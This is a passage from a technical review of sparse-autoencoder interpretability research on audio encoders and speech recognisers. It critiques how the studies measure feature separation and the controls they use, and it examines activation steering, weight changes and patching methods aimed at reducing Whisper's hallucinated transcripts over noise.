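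Evidence from a different method also points to distributed processing of audio. *Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026) studied audio-language models that receive contradictory information in sound and text. It kept a small share of the network's components, called a circuit, and replaced the activations of all the others with those from a different input. When circuits were the same size, such as 10% of components, the audio circuits generally recovered less of the original behaviour than the text circuits. The experiment did not use SAEs, so the scattering in audio is probably not just a product of SAE training. However, the experiment tested whole language models rather than encoders like HuBERT.

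### Erasing one vowel

Aparin and colleagues also tested a simpler property than accent: the letter "A" in recordings of five people saying the alphabet. They removed HuBERT features, starting with those that best distinguish "A", and trained a new classifier on the remaining features after each removal. Removing 1,152 features (19%) erased "A" almost entirely. The other vowels stayed above 0.75 on the Matthews correlation, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, until more than 27% of the features were gone.

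This is some evidence of separation, because "A" disappears before the other vowels. The margin is modest, though, since "A" is gone after 1,152 removals and the other vowels begin to fail after roughly 1,660. If the features were cleanly separated, removing a few would erase "A" and hardly change the other vowels. According to the abstract, erasing a concept takes 19 to 27% of features, but in the experiment 27% is the share that can be removed before the other vowels begin to fail.

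The spoken letters also share sounds. The English names of "A" and "I" both glide towards a similar final vowel, and the name of "U" begins with a consonant. Removing a feature for that shared glide would impair recognition of both "A" and "I", even if the feature responded to only one sound. Isolated vowels from many speakers would make a cleaner test.

The number 1,152 also depends heavily on the classifier, which is logistic regression without regularisation, meaning without a penalty on large weights. With the standard penalty, 160 to 400 removals are enough. Aparin and colleagues prefer the larger number because, they argue, a penalised classifier may overlook information that is still there. They also concede that the unpenalised classifier converges poorly, since there are more features than training recordings. In that situation a classifier can usually fit its training data perfectly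 in many different ways, and its accuracy on new recordings depends partly on which of these the training procedure reaches. A reasonable estimate of the removals needed therefore ranges from 160 to more than 1,000.

The most informative comparison is with HuBERT's raw activations. With the penalty, erasing a vowel took fewer SAE features than raw entries, even though there are eight times as many features to choose from. This favours the SAE. But in the reverse experiment, at layer 9, one or two SAE features were enough to recognise a vowel among the others, and so were one or two raw entries. Finding a single feature that detects a vowel is no evidence that the SAE has separated anything, because HuBERT's own entries already do this on this small dataset.

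### Counting the features behind each vocal property

Mariotte and colleagues measured separation for continuous properties in *Sparse Autoencoders Make Audio Foundation Models more Explainable* (2025). They used VocalSet, ten hours of exercises by 20 professional singers with ten techniques such as vibrato and trill, and four pretrained models: AST, HuBERT, WavLM and the music model MERT. Probes first showed where the techniques were easiest to read:

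| Model | Layer | Accuracy | Layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AST | 6 | 81.8% | 12 | 82.0% |
| MERT | 4 | 72.5% | 7 | 76.2% |
| HuBERT | 3 | 73.0% | 12 | 59.8% |
| WavLM | 1 | 72.5% | 12 | 55.0% |

They then averaged the activations over each recording and trained TopK SAEs with 2,048 features on the averages, at six levels of sparsity ranging from 512 active features per recording down to 20. The accuracy of technique classification from the SAE features stayed close to the original over most of this range. For AST, it was stable down to about 100 active features and fell sharply at 20.

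For the test of separation, a standard toolkit measured 88 acoustic properties in 400 test recordings, including pitch, loudness and the resonances of the vocal tract. Mariotte and colleagues predicted each property from the SAE features with a Lasso regression, a linear model whose penalty pushes many weights to exactly zero. Informativeness is the share of variance that the regression explains. Completeness measures how few features it relies on. In the framework they follow, known as DCI, completeness is one minus a normalised entropy of the weights $w_i$:

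$$C = 1 + \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \log_N p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{|w_i|}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

If all the weight falls on one feature, $C$ is 1. If it is spread evenly over $n$ of the $N$ features, $C = 1 - \log n / \log N$. With 2,048 features, an even spread over 8 gives 0.73 and an even spread over 64 gives 0.45.

The SAE features were about as informative as the original activations, except at very high sparsity, and they were more complete. Completeness also rose as fewer features were active. Mariotte and colleagues say this is expected, since the same information has to fit into fewer active units. But completeness might not have risen if each recording had used a different set of 20 features, because the regression would then have needed many of them.

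The comparison favours the SAE more than it appears to. Completeness depends on the total number of dimensions, which is 768 for the original activations. If the normalisation is the standard one, a property spread evenly over 64 dimensions in both spaces scores 0.37 in the original and 0.45 in the SAE. The published averages also cover only the ten best properties, selected separately for each measure. A property that the regression predicts badly can still have high completeness because the Lasso penalty removed nearly all the weights, so the ten most complete properties may include some that the features barely encode.

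More importantly, completeness measures only half of separation. It is high when each property depends on few features, even if those features also respond to other properties. A single feature that mixed pitch with loudness could give both properties a score of 1. DCI has a separate measure, confusingly called disentanglement, for whether each feature responds to only one property, but Mariotte and colleagues do not report it. They base their conclusion that SAEs improve the disentanglement of voice attributes on completeness alone.

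They also found that properties with higher entropy, whose values are more varied and less predictable, had lower completeness. That fits a doubt about superposition in audio, since continuous quantities may need several features to cover their range. However, the SAEs had little training data. Ten hours of singing at one vector per recording probably gives only a few thousand vectors for 2,048 features. Unless the SAEs are retrained from a different random start, we can't tell how many of these features reflect the audio model and how many reflect that particular set of recordings.

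### Transcoders and noisy recordings

An SAE describes one layer at a time, whereas a transcoder describes what happens between two points in the model. In its usual form, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) defines it, it reads the input $h$ of a feed-forward step, computes a sparse list $z$, and predicts the output $h'$ of that step:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h}' = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

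If a transcoder works, each feature links something the step reads to something it writes, so a researcher can follow a concept through the network. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), an early paper on text models, separately tests how many features are active, how much the model's predictions suffer when the transcoder replaces the original step, and whether a person can see something in common among the examples that activate a feature.

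The transcoders in *Faithful Is Not Interpretable* predict the whole next layer instead, and some do so almost perfectly. Yet in Whisper small, Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues found no class-monosemantic routing, meaning that no route between layers served only one class of sound. The weak correlation between explained variance and class-specific features suggests that the problem extended beyond one encoder.

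Because the transcoder's target is a whole layer, its explained variance of 0.998 may overstate how well it captures what the layer computes. In a residual stream, the next layer equals the current layer plus an update. If the update accounts for 2% of the variance, copying the current layer explains 98%. The transcoder's sparsity makes copying harder, but much of its accuracy could still come from copying. The variance explained by a plain copy would be a natural baseline. The usual transcoder design avoids the problem by predicting only the feed-forward step's contribution.

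Batra and colleagues also tested whether features stay stable when the recording changes, which agreement between training runs does not measure. When they corrupted the audio, Whisper small's overall activations kept pointing in nearly the same direction, but the sparse features that mattered to the classifier stopped being active. Whisper small also had the largest drop in score of all the encoders.

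Cosine similarity, the usual measure of how much an activation has changed, can stay close to 1 even when a feature disappears. Suppose an activation has length 10, and the feature for a dog's bark contributes a part of length 1 at right angles to the rest. If noise removes that part, the remaining vector has length $\sqrt{99} \approx 9.95$, and its cosine similarity to the original is 0.995. Sparsity rules make such losses more abrupt, because a feature that falls just below the threshold or just outside the $k$ largest drops to zero. A feature found in clean recordings therefore needs a separate test with noise, echo or music in the background before anyone uses it as a detector. *AudioSAE* mixes some noise and music into its training audio, but its agreement tests use ordinary recordings.

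The encoders also differed in how many SAE features carried the evidence for a label. CLAP-HTSAT, which was trained on pairs of sounds and written descriptions, concentrated it in about eight features on average, while the speech encoders used broader sets of more polysemantic features. One plausible reason is that the labels in such tests, such as "dog" or "siren", are close to the words in CLAP's training captions, whereas nothing in HuBERT's training encouraged it to group sounds that way. If so, the number of features per label partly measures how well the labels suit the encoder, and a speech encoder might need just as few if the labels were phonemes.

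### Comparing features with brain recordings

Aparin and colleagues also looked for SAE features that follow brain activity. They used published recordings from 19 people listening to 15 minutes of audiobooks, taken with electrodes on the scalp (EEG). For each feature, they modelled the signal $r(t)$ at one electrode as a delayed and weighted copy of the feature's activation $s(t)$:

$$r(t) = \sum_{\tau} w(\tau)\, s(t - \tau) + \varepsilon(t)$$

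If a weight $w(\tau)$ differs reliably from zero, the signal tends to follow the feature after a delay of $\tau$. The researchers tested 1,000 randomly chosen features from each model, all active at least once a second on average. They used six minutes of the recordings to select the delays with the strongest positive and negative weights, and the other nine to test whether those weights replicated.

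About 1% of the Whisper features and 1.5% of the HuBERT features passed, or 10 to 15 features per model. Aparin and colleagues applied a Holm–Bonferroni correction, which keeps the probability of even one false positive across all the tests below 5%. The correlations are therefore probably real, even though uncorrected tests at the 5% level would pass more features than this by chance. Many of the features that passed respond to particular vowels.

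The meaning of the correlations is less clear. Vowels are the loudest parts of speech, and the brain's response to speech follows its loudness, so a vowel feature could match the brain signal even if HuBERT and the brain represent vowels in unrelated ways. Some of the correlations occur at almost zero delay, before the brain could have processed the sound. Aparin and colleagues point out that both encoders also use sound that comes after the current frame, so a feature can be active early or late relative to what a listener has heard. This makes the delays hard to interpret.

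The experiment also does not show that the SAE was necessary. *Mapping Whisper Representations to Human ECoG Responses with Interpretable Time-Resolved Neural Encoding* (2026) models recordings from electrodes on the surface of the brain using Whisper's ordinary activations. *AudioSAE* does not run the EEG test on 768 raw HuBERT entries or on the audiobook's loudness curve, comparisons that would show whether SAE features do any better.

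### Which controls the studies ran

The EEG test is typical in this respect. Each of the tests above gives a score, and the score is meaningful only next to the score of something simpler. Raw activation entries are the minimum, because they show what the audio model offers without an SAE. These are the controls in the three audio studies:

| Study | Second random start | Raw activations | PCA | Untrained audio model |
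|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AudioSAE* | HuBERT only | Classification and vowel tests | No | No |
| Mariotte and colleagues | No | Prediction and completeness | No | No |
| *AR&D* | No | Naming, human ratings, steering | No | No |

A comparison with raw activations can be unfair to either side. In *AR&D*, the highest monosemanticity score was 9.33 for SAE features and 1.14 for raw entries. Experts' own descriptions of the clips were also much closer to the automatic names for SAE features (a CLAP similarity of 0.84) than to those for raw entries (0.47). However, the pipeline keeps only the 5,000 features with the best monosemanticity scores. If the activations have 4,096 entries, the width of Qwen-7B, the SAE has 32,768 features, so the experts rated names from its best 15%. There are fewer than 5,000 raw entries, so all of them would have passed the same filter. Comparing the best 15% of each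 would be fairer and would probably shrink the gap, though it might not change the outcome.

Comparing SAE features with the raw activations as a whole tests whether the features keep the information, but not whether each feature is interpretable. *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders* trains one accent classifier on the original vector and another on the SAE features, and treats a small drop in F1 as a sign of interpretability. This comparison corrects for some codecs containing more accent information than others. But an arbitrary rotation of the original vector would cause no drop for an ordinary linear classifier, and the rotated vector's entries would be no easier to interpret. In the study by Diwan and colleagues, random projections even did better than SAE features on a similar test.

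PCA, or principal component analysis, finds the directions in which activations vary most, at right angles to each other. It has no random starting values and takes little computation, so an SAE should at least beat it. A fair comparison gives both methods the same number of active directions per position. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this on text models with 64 coefficients. In GPT-2, the first 64 components after the leading one left 54% of the variance unexplained. Choosing the 64 largest coefficients separately for each token reduced this to 36%, and a standard SAE reduced it to 14%. The second version of PCA is the better control, since an SAE also chooses its active features separately for each token. An audio version should include the tests for phonemes and laughter as well as reconstruction, because a few strong components might already track loudness,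 pitch or the presence of speech.

Testing an untrained model is the strictest of these controls, and probably the most important one for audio. The researcher gives the audio model random weights, trains an SAE on its activations and repeats every test. Anything that still works comes from the sound, the architecture or the SAE, not from what the model learned. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) ran this control on GPT-2. Agreement between random starts collapsed on the untrained model, but automatic descriptions of the features could still score well, so high agreement is better evidence of learned structure than a plausible description.

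That may be less true of audio. Text reaches a model as arbitrary token numbers, but a spectrogram already separates silence from speech and a hum from a click, and a random network preserves some of these differences. Tanibata and colleagues could decode the boundaries between speech sounds from barely trained models, so an SAE on an untrained HuBERT might find boundary features that reappear in every run. The phoneme labels would be a better test, since phonemes were still hard to decode that early in training.

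Researchers can also randomize parts of the SAE itself. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) froze some of the SAE's components at random values. On text models, these SAEs came close to fully trained ones in interpretability, probing and editing. On artificial data with known features, the trained SAEs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the true features. Audio researchers could run a similar test by mixing known sounds at known times, training an SAE directly on the mixtures instead of on a model's activations, and counting how many of the sounds get their own feature.

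## Steering speech recognition models

Whisper often writes text when nobody is speaking. These hallucinations are the best-measured target for steering in audio, because researchers can count them on recordings of noise and measure side effects on ordinary speech. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) cites a study by Koenecke and colleagues of more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings for research on the language disorder aphasia. In that study, about 1% of Whisper's transcripts contained phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken, and 38% of these were harmful, for example because they described violence. Whisper hallucinated more often for speakers with longer pauses.

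### Why Whisper writes text over noise

Nobody checked Whisper's 680,000 hours of training data by hand. Aparin and colleagues point out that some music, noise or silence may be paired with unrelated text, which would teach the model to connect the two. The decoder adds to the problem because it predicts each token from both the encoder's activations and the text so far. When the sound contains little evidence, the prediction depends mostly on which words usually follow each other.

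*Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025) ran Whisper large-v3 on UrbanSound8K, a set of 8,732 clips of city noise up to four seconds long. The model transcribed 55% of them as "so". About 8.5% of the hallucinations were longer than five tokens.

Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Transcription*, showed how the decoder makes up text when the encoder gives it incomplete information. They skipped the top layers of large-v3's encoder and gave the decoder the activations of an earlier layer, a method they call the encoder lens. With layers 20 to 27 of 32, the decoder sometimes started with the right words and continued with fluent, unrelated text. A recording that begins "Yes, I need repose" became "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom." From layer 27 to layer 30, the output often became repetitive, and only the last two layers gave correct transcripts. The decoder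 never received such activations in training, so this is only indirect evidence about how it handles noisy audio.

### How the text passes Whisper's filter

Whisper computes two confidence values for each segment. The first, $p$, is the probability of a special marker that means "no speech". The second, $l$, is the average log-probability of the tokens in the transcript. The standard code discards the text only if

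$$p > 0.6 \quad \text{and} \quad l < -1.0$$

An average of −1.0 corresponds to a typical token probability of $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$. Suppose Whisper transcribes the sound of rain as "thank you", with $p = 0.9$ and a probability of 0.6 for each token. Then $l = \ln 0.6 \approx -0.51$, which is above −1.0, so the text stays in the transcript even though $p$ is high. The second condition keeps real speech in the transcript when $p$ is wrongly high, but it also keeps confident hallucinations. According to Aparin and colleagues, hallucinations often have an unexpectedly low $p$ as well, in which case neither condition for removing them is met.

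Some production systems don't have this filter at all. Zolkepli notes that vLLM, a program for running models on servers, doesn't offer either threshold.

### Different ways of counting

Both papers on steering count hallucinations from Whisper's confidence values, without reading the transcripts. *AudioSAE* counts a clip of noise as a false detection if $p < 0.5$. In the follow-up on hallucinations, Aparin and colleagues count it if $p < 0.6$ or $l > -1.0$, which is when the standard filter would keep the text. Wang and colleagues count any transcript that isn't empty, and Zolkepli also counts transcripts that contain actual words rather than just a full stop.

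The choice of rule changes the rate enormously. These figures are all for FSD50K with speech-related clips removed, although the exact selection of clips differs:

| Model | What counts as a hallucination | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper small | $p < 0.5$ | 27% |
| Whisper small | $p < 0.6$ or $l > -1.0$ | 81% |
| Whisper large-v3 | $p < 0.6$ or $l > -1.0$ | 74% |
| Whisper large-v3 | Transcript contains words | 90% |
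| Whisper large-v3 | Transcript is not empty | 100% |

A lower false detection rate in *AudioSAE* therefore may not mean less invented text. If steering raises $p$ from 0.4 to 0.55, the clip no longer counts as a false detection, but the standard filter still keeps the transcript. The follow-up's rule is better because it matches what a user of the standard code would see. But without the filter, a steered model could write the same sentence with lower confidence and still count as a success.

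### From labelled noise to a steered activation

The two papers follow nearly the same procedure:

1. Run Whisper on many clips without speech and label each clip by whether it counts as a hallucination.
2. Run the SAE on the encoder's activations and reduce each feature to one number per clip. The follow-up averages the feature over the frames in which it is active.
3. Train a logistic regression, a linear classifier, to predict the label from these numbers. It gives each feature $j$ a weight $\beta_j$, which is positive if the feature goes with hallucinations.
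4. Keep the $k$ features with the largest weights, ignoring sign. Set the direction $s_j$ to −1 for those with a positive weight and +1 for those with a negative weight. All other features have $s_j = 0$.
5. While Whisper runs, shift the selected features in every frame, decode the result, and pass it on in place of the original activation.

Both classes in step 3 consist of noise, so the classifier learns which noises Whisper mistakes for speech, not how noise differs from speech. The procedure doesn't ensure that the selected features are irrelevant to real speech, so any side effects only show up when someone tests the steered model on speech.

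In *AudioSAE*, a classifier with the best 100 features did about as well as one with all 6,144, but one with a single feature did much worse on two of the three noise datasets. The follow-up measures the classifier by AUC, the probability that a random clip that makes Whisper hallucinate gets a higher score than a random clip that doesn't. Averaged over layers, the AUC on test noise was 0.74 for Whisper small and 0.80 for large-v3 with SAE features, and 0.76 and 0.77 with raw activations. An AUC of 0.80 means that one pair in five is in the wrong order, so Aparin and colleagues overstate the result when they describe the two kinds of clip as linearly separable. AUC was highest in the last encoder layers, so they tuned the steering on the final one.

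The difference-of-means method uses the same labels without an SAE or a classifier. In the follow-up, it subtracts the average activation on clips where the model hallucinates from the average on the other clips, then adds $\alpha$ times the difference to every frame.

### Adding or multiplying

*AudioSAE* shifts every selected feature by the same amount, $\alpha$. In the follow-up, Aparin and colleagues instead scale the shift to each feature's typical value $\bar z_j$, its average over a reference dataset, and also try a rule that multiplies:

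$$\text{adding: } z_j' = z_j + \alpha\, s_j\, \bar z_j \qquad\qquad \text{multiplying: } z_j' = z_j\, \alpha^{s_j}$$

For a feature with a value of 2.0, a typical value of 1.5 and a direction of −1, adding with $\alpha = 1$ gives $2.0 - 1.5 = 0.5$. Multiplying with $\alpha = 3$ gives $2.0 / 3 \approx 0.67$, so the two rules have a similar effect on this frame.

In a frame where the feature is inactive, multiplying leaves the value at 0, but adding gives −1.5, which the SAE never produces. If the direction is +1, adding switches the feature on in every frame, while multiplying can only strengthen it where it is already active. The additive rule therefore has more influence, and for Whisper small it reduced hallucinations more when few features were steered. Multiplying preserved the word error rate better when many features were steered. Aparin and colleagues chose the additive rule, with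 $\alpha = 3$ and 25 features for Whisper small and $\alpha = 5$ and 10 features for large-v3.

These settings push features well below zero instead of just switching them off. With $\alpha = 3$, a feature at its typical value of 1.5 ends up at −3.0, and with $\alpha = 5$ it ends up at −6.0. The decoder then subtracts the feature's direction.

Like steering with a single feature, the additive rule amounts to ordinary steering:

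$$\hat h' = \hat h + \alpha \sum_{j} s_j\, \bar z_j\, d_j$$

where $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$ and $\hat h$ is the unsteered reconstruction. The sum doesn't depend on the recording, so the method adds one fixed vector to every frame. (If the code rescales the result to each activation's original length, the size of the shift varies between frames but its direction doesn't.) Once someone has computed this vector, they could add it to Whisper's original activations and avoid the reconstruction error. Multiplying is different, because its effect depends on which features are active.

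### The first results on Whisper small

Aparin and colleagues tested 100 features, selected on FSD50K, against the best difference-of-means vector, computed on MUSAN. The figures are the rate of false detections on three noise datasets and the word error rate on clean LibriSpeech:

| | No steering | Difference of means, $\alpha = 3$ | SAE, $\alpha = 1$ | SAE, $\alpha = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSAN | 33% | 20% | 12% | 0% |
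| FSD50K | 26% | 15% | 9% | 1% |
| WHAM | 51% | 32% | 14% | 3% |
| Word error rate | 5.2% | 5.3% | 5.5% | 98.4% |

With $\alpha = 1$, the reported average for false detections fell from 0.37 to 0.11, or by 70%, while the word error rate rose from 5.1% without the SAE to 5.5%. (The entries in the table average just under 0.12.) With $\alpha = 3$, false detections almost disappeared, but the model also lost almost all its ability to transcribe speech. The experiments included no strength between 1 and 3, so it is unclear where transcription begins to collapse.

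Part of the improvement probably comes from inserting the SAE. The tables in *AudioSAE* are inconsistent about whether the SAE alone lowers the WHAM rate to 36%. It probably does, because the rate was also 36% when Aparin and colleagues shifted only one feature by 0.5, and such a small change should have little effect. If so, inserting the SAE lowers the average rate from 37% to about 30%, and steering lowers it further to 12%.

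The comparison with the difference-of-means vector also gives the SAE an advantage. The vector was tested only up to $\alpha = 3$, where the word error rate was 5.3%, so there was room to steer harder before reaching the SAE's 5.5%. The vector's quality depended heavily on the dataset. The one computed on WHAM raised the rate of false speech detections on WHAM from 51% to 57%. Aparin and colleagues chose the best settings for both methods on the same datasets they used to report results.

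### Results on two models and two languages

The follow-up is a better test. Aparin and colleagues used 61,896 noise clips for training and tuning and kept 26,963 others for the final evaluation. They also added a larger model and a second language. The table shows the hallucination rate on all test noise, the word error rate for English and the character error rate for Chinese, all in percent:

| Model and method | Encoder layers | Noise | LibriSpeech clean | LibriSpeech other | FLEURS Chinese | AISHELL-1 Chinese |
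|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, no steering | – | 72.6 | 3.5 | 10.3 | 22.0 | 27.0 |
| Small, difference of means | 12 | 65.6 | 3.5 | 8.8 | 32.3 | 33.0 |
| Small, difference of means | 6, 9 and 12 | 40.6 | 5.0 | 10.8 | 62.4 | 39.7 |
| Small, SAE | 11 | 38.1 | 4.1 | 9.1 | 33.6 | 35.7 |
| Small, SAE | 12 | 14.1 | 4.5 | 11.3 | 79.0 | 93.0 |
| Large-v3, no steering | – | 86.9 | 2.1 | 4.0 | 9.3 | 10.5 |
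| Large-v3, difference of means | 32 | 82.4 | 4.1 | 6.7 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Large-v3, SAE | 32 | 29.0 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 42.9 | 39.3 |
| Large-v3, SAE | 26 and 32 | 27.3 | 3.7 | 7.6 | 59.9 | 66.2 |

The abstract reports that SAE steering cuts Whisper small's hallucinations on noise from 72.6% to 14.1%, with small losses on speech. For large-v3, it gives the result of steering layers 26 and 32 together, a drop from 86.9% to 27.3%. But at that setting, large-v3's word error rate on the harder LibriSpeech recordings almost doubles. Steering layer 32 alone is the better choice, because it lowers the hallucination rate to 29.0% and adds less than one point to either English error rate.

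In Chinese, SAE steering makes both models much worse, and Whisper small becomes unusable. The lack of Chinese speech in the SAEs' training data explains only part of this. On AISHELL-1, Whisper small's error rate was about 36% with the SAE alone, averaged over layers, and 93% after steering, so most of the damage seems to come from the steering vector. The difference-of-means vector, which needs no SAE, also raised the error in three of the four single-layer Chinese comparisons, but by much less.

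One of the failed settings shows why the hallucination rate should be judged alongside accuracy on real speech. Steering layer 1 of Whisper small lowered the hallucination rate on noise to 0.9%, the best figure in the paper, but the character error rate on Chinese FLEURS rose to 751%. Wrong and missing characters can account for at most 100 percentage points, so the output must have contained at least six and a half extra characters for every character in the correct transcript.

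The speech tests also leave out speech with long pauses, because they use recordings of people reading aloud. Koenecke and colleagues found more hallucinations among people who paused for longer. The steering vector is applied to every frame, so it would be useful to know whether it removes invented text from a pause without harming the transcription of the words on either side.

### How much the SAE adds

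In English, SAE steering clearly did better than the difference-of-means vector. For large-v3 at layer 32, it removed far more hallucinations and did less damage to transcription. For Whisper small, the fairest comparison is between SAE steering at layer 11 and difference-of-means steering at layers 6, 9 and 12, because they left similar hallucination rates (38.1% and 40.6%). SAE steering had lower error rates on all four speech datasets in the table, including the Chinese ones.

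This shows that the whole procedure found a better vector, but the SAE is only one part of it. The SAE method also selects features with a classifier, while the other method subtracts averages. Subtracting averages captures everything that differs between the two groups of clips, such as loudness or the proportion of traffic noise. A classifier can give little weight to differences that don't help predict hallucinations.

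The experiment lacks a control that uses the weights of a classifier trained on raw activations as the steering vector. This would need the same labels but no SAE. Since raw activations predicted hallucinations about as well as SAE features did, this vector might steer just as well, in which case the SAE would be unnecessary for this task. A worse result would be good evidence that SAE features provide better steering directions.

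The SAE could still help explain what the steering changes, but neither paper describes what the selected features respond to. They might detect voice-like sounds, a type of background noise, or something specific to recordings from certain datasets. Sadov's suppression of "th" started from a named feature and tested whether the transcript changed accordingly. The hallucination experiments are much larger, but they don't test whether a feature's name predicts its effect.

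### Changing the weights instead

Wang and colleagues changed the decoder. Each decoder layer of large-v3 has 20 self-attention heads, which are parallel parts of the attention step that relate each token to the earlier text. Wang and colleagues switched off one head number at a time, in all layers at once. Masking heads 1, 6 and 11 together lowered the hallucination rate on UrbanSound8K from 99.97% to 24.1%. They then restored these heads and fine-tuned only their weights, using 105 hours of non-speech audio paired with empty transcripts. These are the results next to the steering results for the same model, in percent:

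| Method | UrbanSound8K | LibriSpeech clean | LibriSpeech other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking three heads | 24.1 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Fine-tuning three heads | 15.5 | 2.2 | 4.1 |
| SAE steering, layer 32 | 30.7 | 2.4 | 4.9 |
| SAE steering, layers 26 and 32 | 19.9 | 3.7 | 7.6 |

Fine-tuning is better in every column. Its lead on UrbanSound8K may be larger than it looks, because Wang and colleagues count every non-empty transcript, while Aparin and colleagues don't count text that the standard filter would remove. But Wang and colleagues chose the three heads using UrbanSound8K, while the steering papers' follow-up used it only for the final test.

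Training on noise alone can leave a model unable to transcribe speech. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the entire decoder this way, hallucinations fell to 0.01%, but the word error rate rose to 100%. Zolkepli found a milder form of the problem in a Malay version of Whisper whose training data included non-speech audio. It wrote words for only 9.3% of non-speech clips, but it recovered just 41.1% of spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for the base model. It also returned nothing for 58% of clips with repeated speech.

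To solve this, Zolkepli collected the phrases Whisper tends to invent, generated recordings of a synthetic voice speaking them, and trained on these along with the noise. Zolkepli compared 33 pairs of training runs that differed only in whether they included the spoken phrases. Including them reduced invented words in 31 pairs and improved the recovery of real phrases in 32. The best model output words for 2.4% of silent clips, down from 61.9%, and recovered 82.7% of spoken phrases.

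The same test would be useful for steering. A vector that stops a model from transcribing rain as "thank you" could also make it omit the phrase when a caller says it at the end of a conversation. LibriSpeech consists of audiobooks, which contain few such cases, so the word error rate on it would hardly reveal the problem.

### Tracing errors through the recogniser

Steering the encoder and changing the decoder each reduce hallucinations, so the error can't be attributed to either one alone. Glazer and colleagues used several methods from language-model research to find where large-v3 determines its output.

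The logit lens reads the decoder's prediction before the last layer. At each layer $\ell$, it takes the residual stream $r^{\ell}$ and multiplies it by the matrix $E$ that normally turns the final activation into token scores:

$$z^{\ell} = E\, r^{\ell}$$

Glazer and colleagues applied the logit lens to Whisper on 600 utterances in six languages. The probability of the token that Whisper eventually chose stayed low until about layer 20 of 32, then rose sharply. From around layer 25, the other leading candidates also sounded more like the chosen token. Steering the decoder before layer 20 would therefore act before the logit lens can detect which word Whisper will choose, although the lens can miss information that early layers store in a different form.

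Activation patching replaces part of the model's computation with activations from another recording, to test whether that part affects the output. With $a$ for the original activation and $a_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the one from the other recording,

$$\tilde a = (1-\alpha)\,a + \alpha\, a_{\mathrm{ref}}$$

Glazer and colleagues generated 700 sentences containing an unexpected word that sounds like an expected one, such as "white lice" instead of "white rice". Whisper wrote the expected word in 153 of them. Patching in activations from white noise restored the spoken word in 136 of these cases, and patches in the encoder alone could restore it in 130. Glazer and colleagues conclude that the encoder already contains expectations about meaning. To support this, they show that a probe on the last encoder layer could tell pairs of categories apart, such as countries and clothing, with an average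 accuracy of 85.6%.

These numbers overstate the patching result. The experiment tried patches throughout the model, and the totals appear to count a sentence as restored if any of them worked. When two words sound almost the same, some random disturbances will change one into the other. The paper doesn't report how often the same patches spoiled the 547 sentences that Whisper had transcribed correctly. That figure would help to distinguish a specific effect from general disruption.

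The cause of repetition, another common type of hallucination, seems easier to locate. Glazer and colleagues patched or removed parts of Whisper's decoder on 102 English and Japanese recordings that tend to make the model repeat itself. Changing the cross-attention in layer 23, which brings in information from the encoder, fixed 76% of the cases, and changing it in layer 18 fixed another 13%. Changing only one head in layer 18 suppressed 78.1% of repetitions. Changing self-attention or the feed-forward steps had no measurable effect. The heads that Wang and colleagues found for noise are in self-attention, so the two types of hallucination may need different interventions. Glazer and colleagues don't report the word error rate on ordinary speech after these changes, so it is unclear whether the head could be switched off in practice.

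They also trained probes on the decoder's activations at the final token to distinguish speech from noise that Whisper had transcribed as coherent words. The probes were 100% accurate from layer 10 to layer 28. The decoder therefore contains information about the absence of speech even after it has written a sentence. However, the final token's activation also reflects that sentence, so a probe could succeed by recognising typical hallucinated phrases. The speech and the noise also came from different datasets, which may have made the task easier.

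If such a probe remained accurate on new recordings, a recogniser could discard its text whenever the probe detected noise, without changing any activations. This would avoid the damage to Chinese and English transcription, except where the probe mistook speech for noise. Steering should have to beat this simpler method, but neither steering paper compares the two.

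## Steering audio-language models

Whisper's decoder receives the encoded sound through cross-attention. An audio-language model such as Qwen2-Audio instead puts the encoded sound into the language model's input, at about 25 positions per second of audio, usually followed by the words of the question. Researchers can therefore steer it by changing the audio encoder, the audio positions inside the language model, or only the text positions.

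### Where to intervene

Steering the encoder changes everything the language model receives about the sound. This suits acoustic properties such as accent, but the change applies whatever the user asks, and a strong one can make the words unrecognizable to the model. Steering the audio positions inside the language model carries the same risk. However, it can change those positions when rewording the question can't, because each position draws only on earlier ones and the question may come after the recording.

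Steering only the text positions leaves the encoded sound intact, but the answer may change for the wrong reason. For example, a vector for happiness may only make the word "happy" more likely, whatever the voice sounds like.

*SALSA* (Yegorova, Gerogiannis and colleagues, 2026) compared steering the encoder with steering the language model at the audio positions. The model stayed frozen, and only the steering vectors were trained, to make correct transcripts more likely. With 2,000 training examples, encoder vectors lowered Qwen2-Audio's word error rate on one set of children's speech from 28.6% to 15.8%. Vectors at the audio positions helped only a little, and steering both places was no better than steering the encoder alone. On a more varied set of children's conversations, training encoder vectors on 500 examples lowered the error rate from 30.5% to 24.9%, but training on 2,000 raised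 it to 38.7%. The vectors are the same for every speaker, which may be why they fit this group badly.

The encoder also did best in Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder-Side Neuron Identification and Amplification for Acoustic Perception in Large Audio-Language Models*. They used multiple-choice questions about ten properties of a voice, with recordings whose words suggest a wrong answer. Their method runs the encoder on the recording and on noise of the same length, and scores each feed-forward neuron $i$ by the difference between its highest activations:

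$$s_i = \max_t a_i^{\text{real}}(t) - \max_t a_i^{\text{noise}}(t)$$

Multiplying the activations of the top neurons by a constant above 1 raised the accuracy of Audio Flamingo 3 from 13.1% to 38.8%. Amplifying neurons at the language model's audio positions gave an accuracy of only 13.5%.

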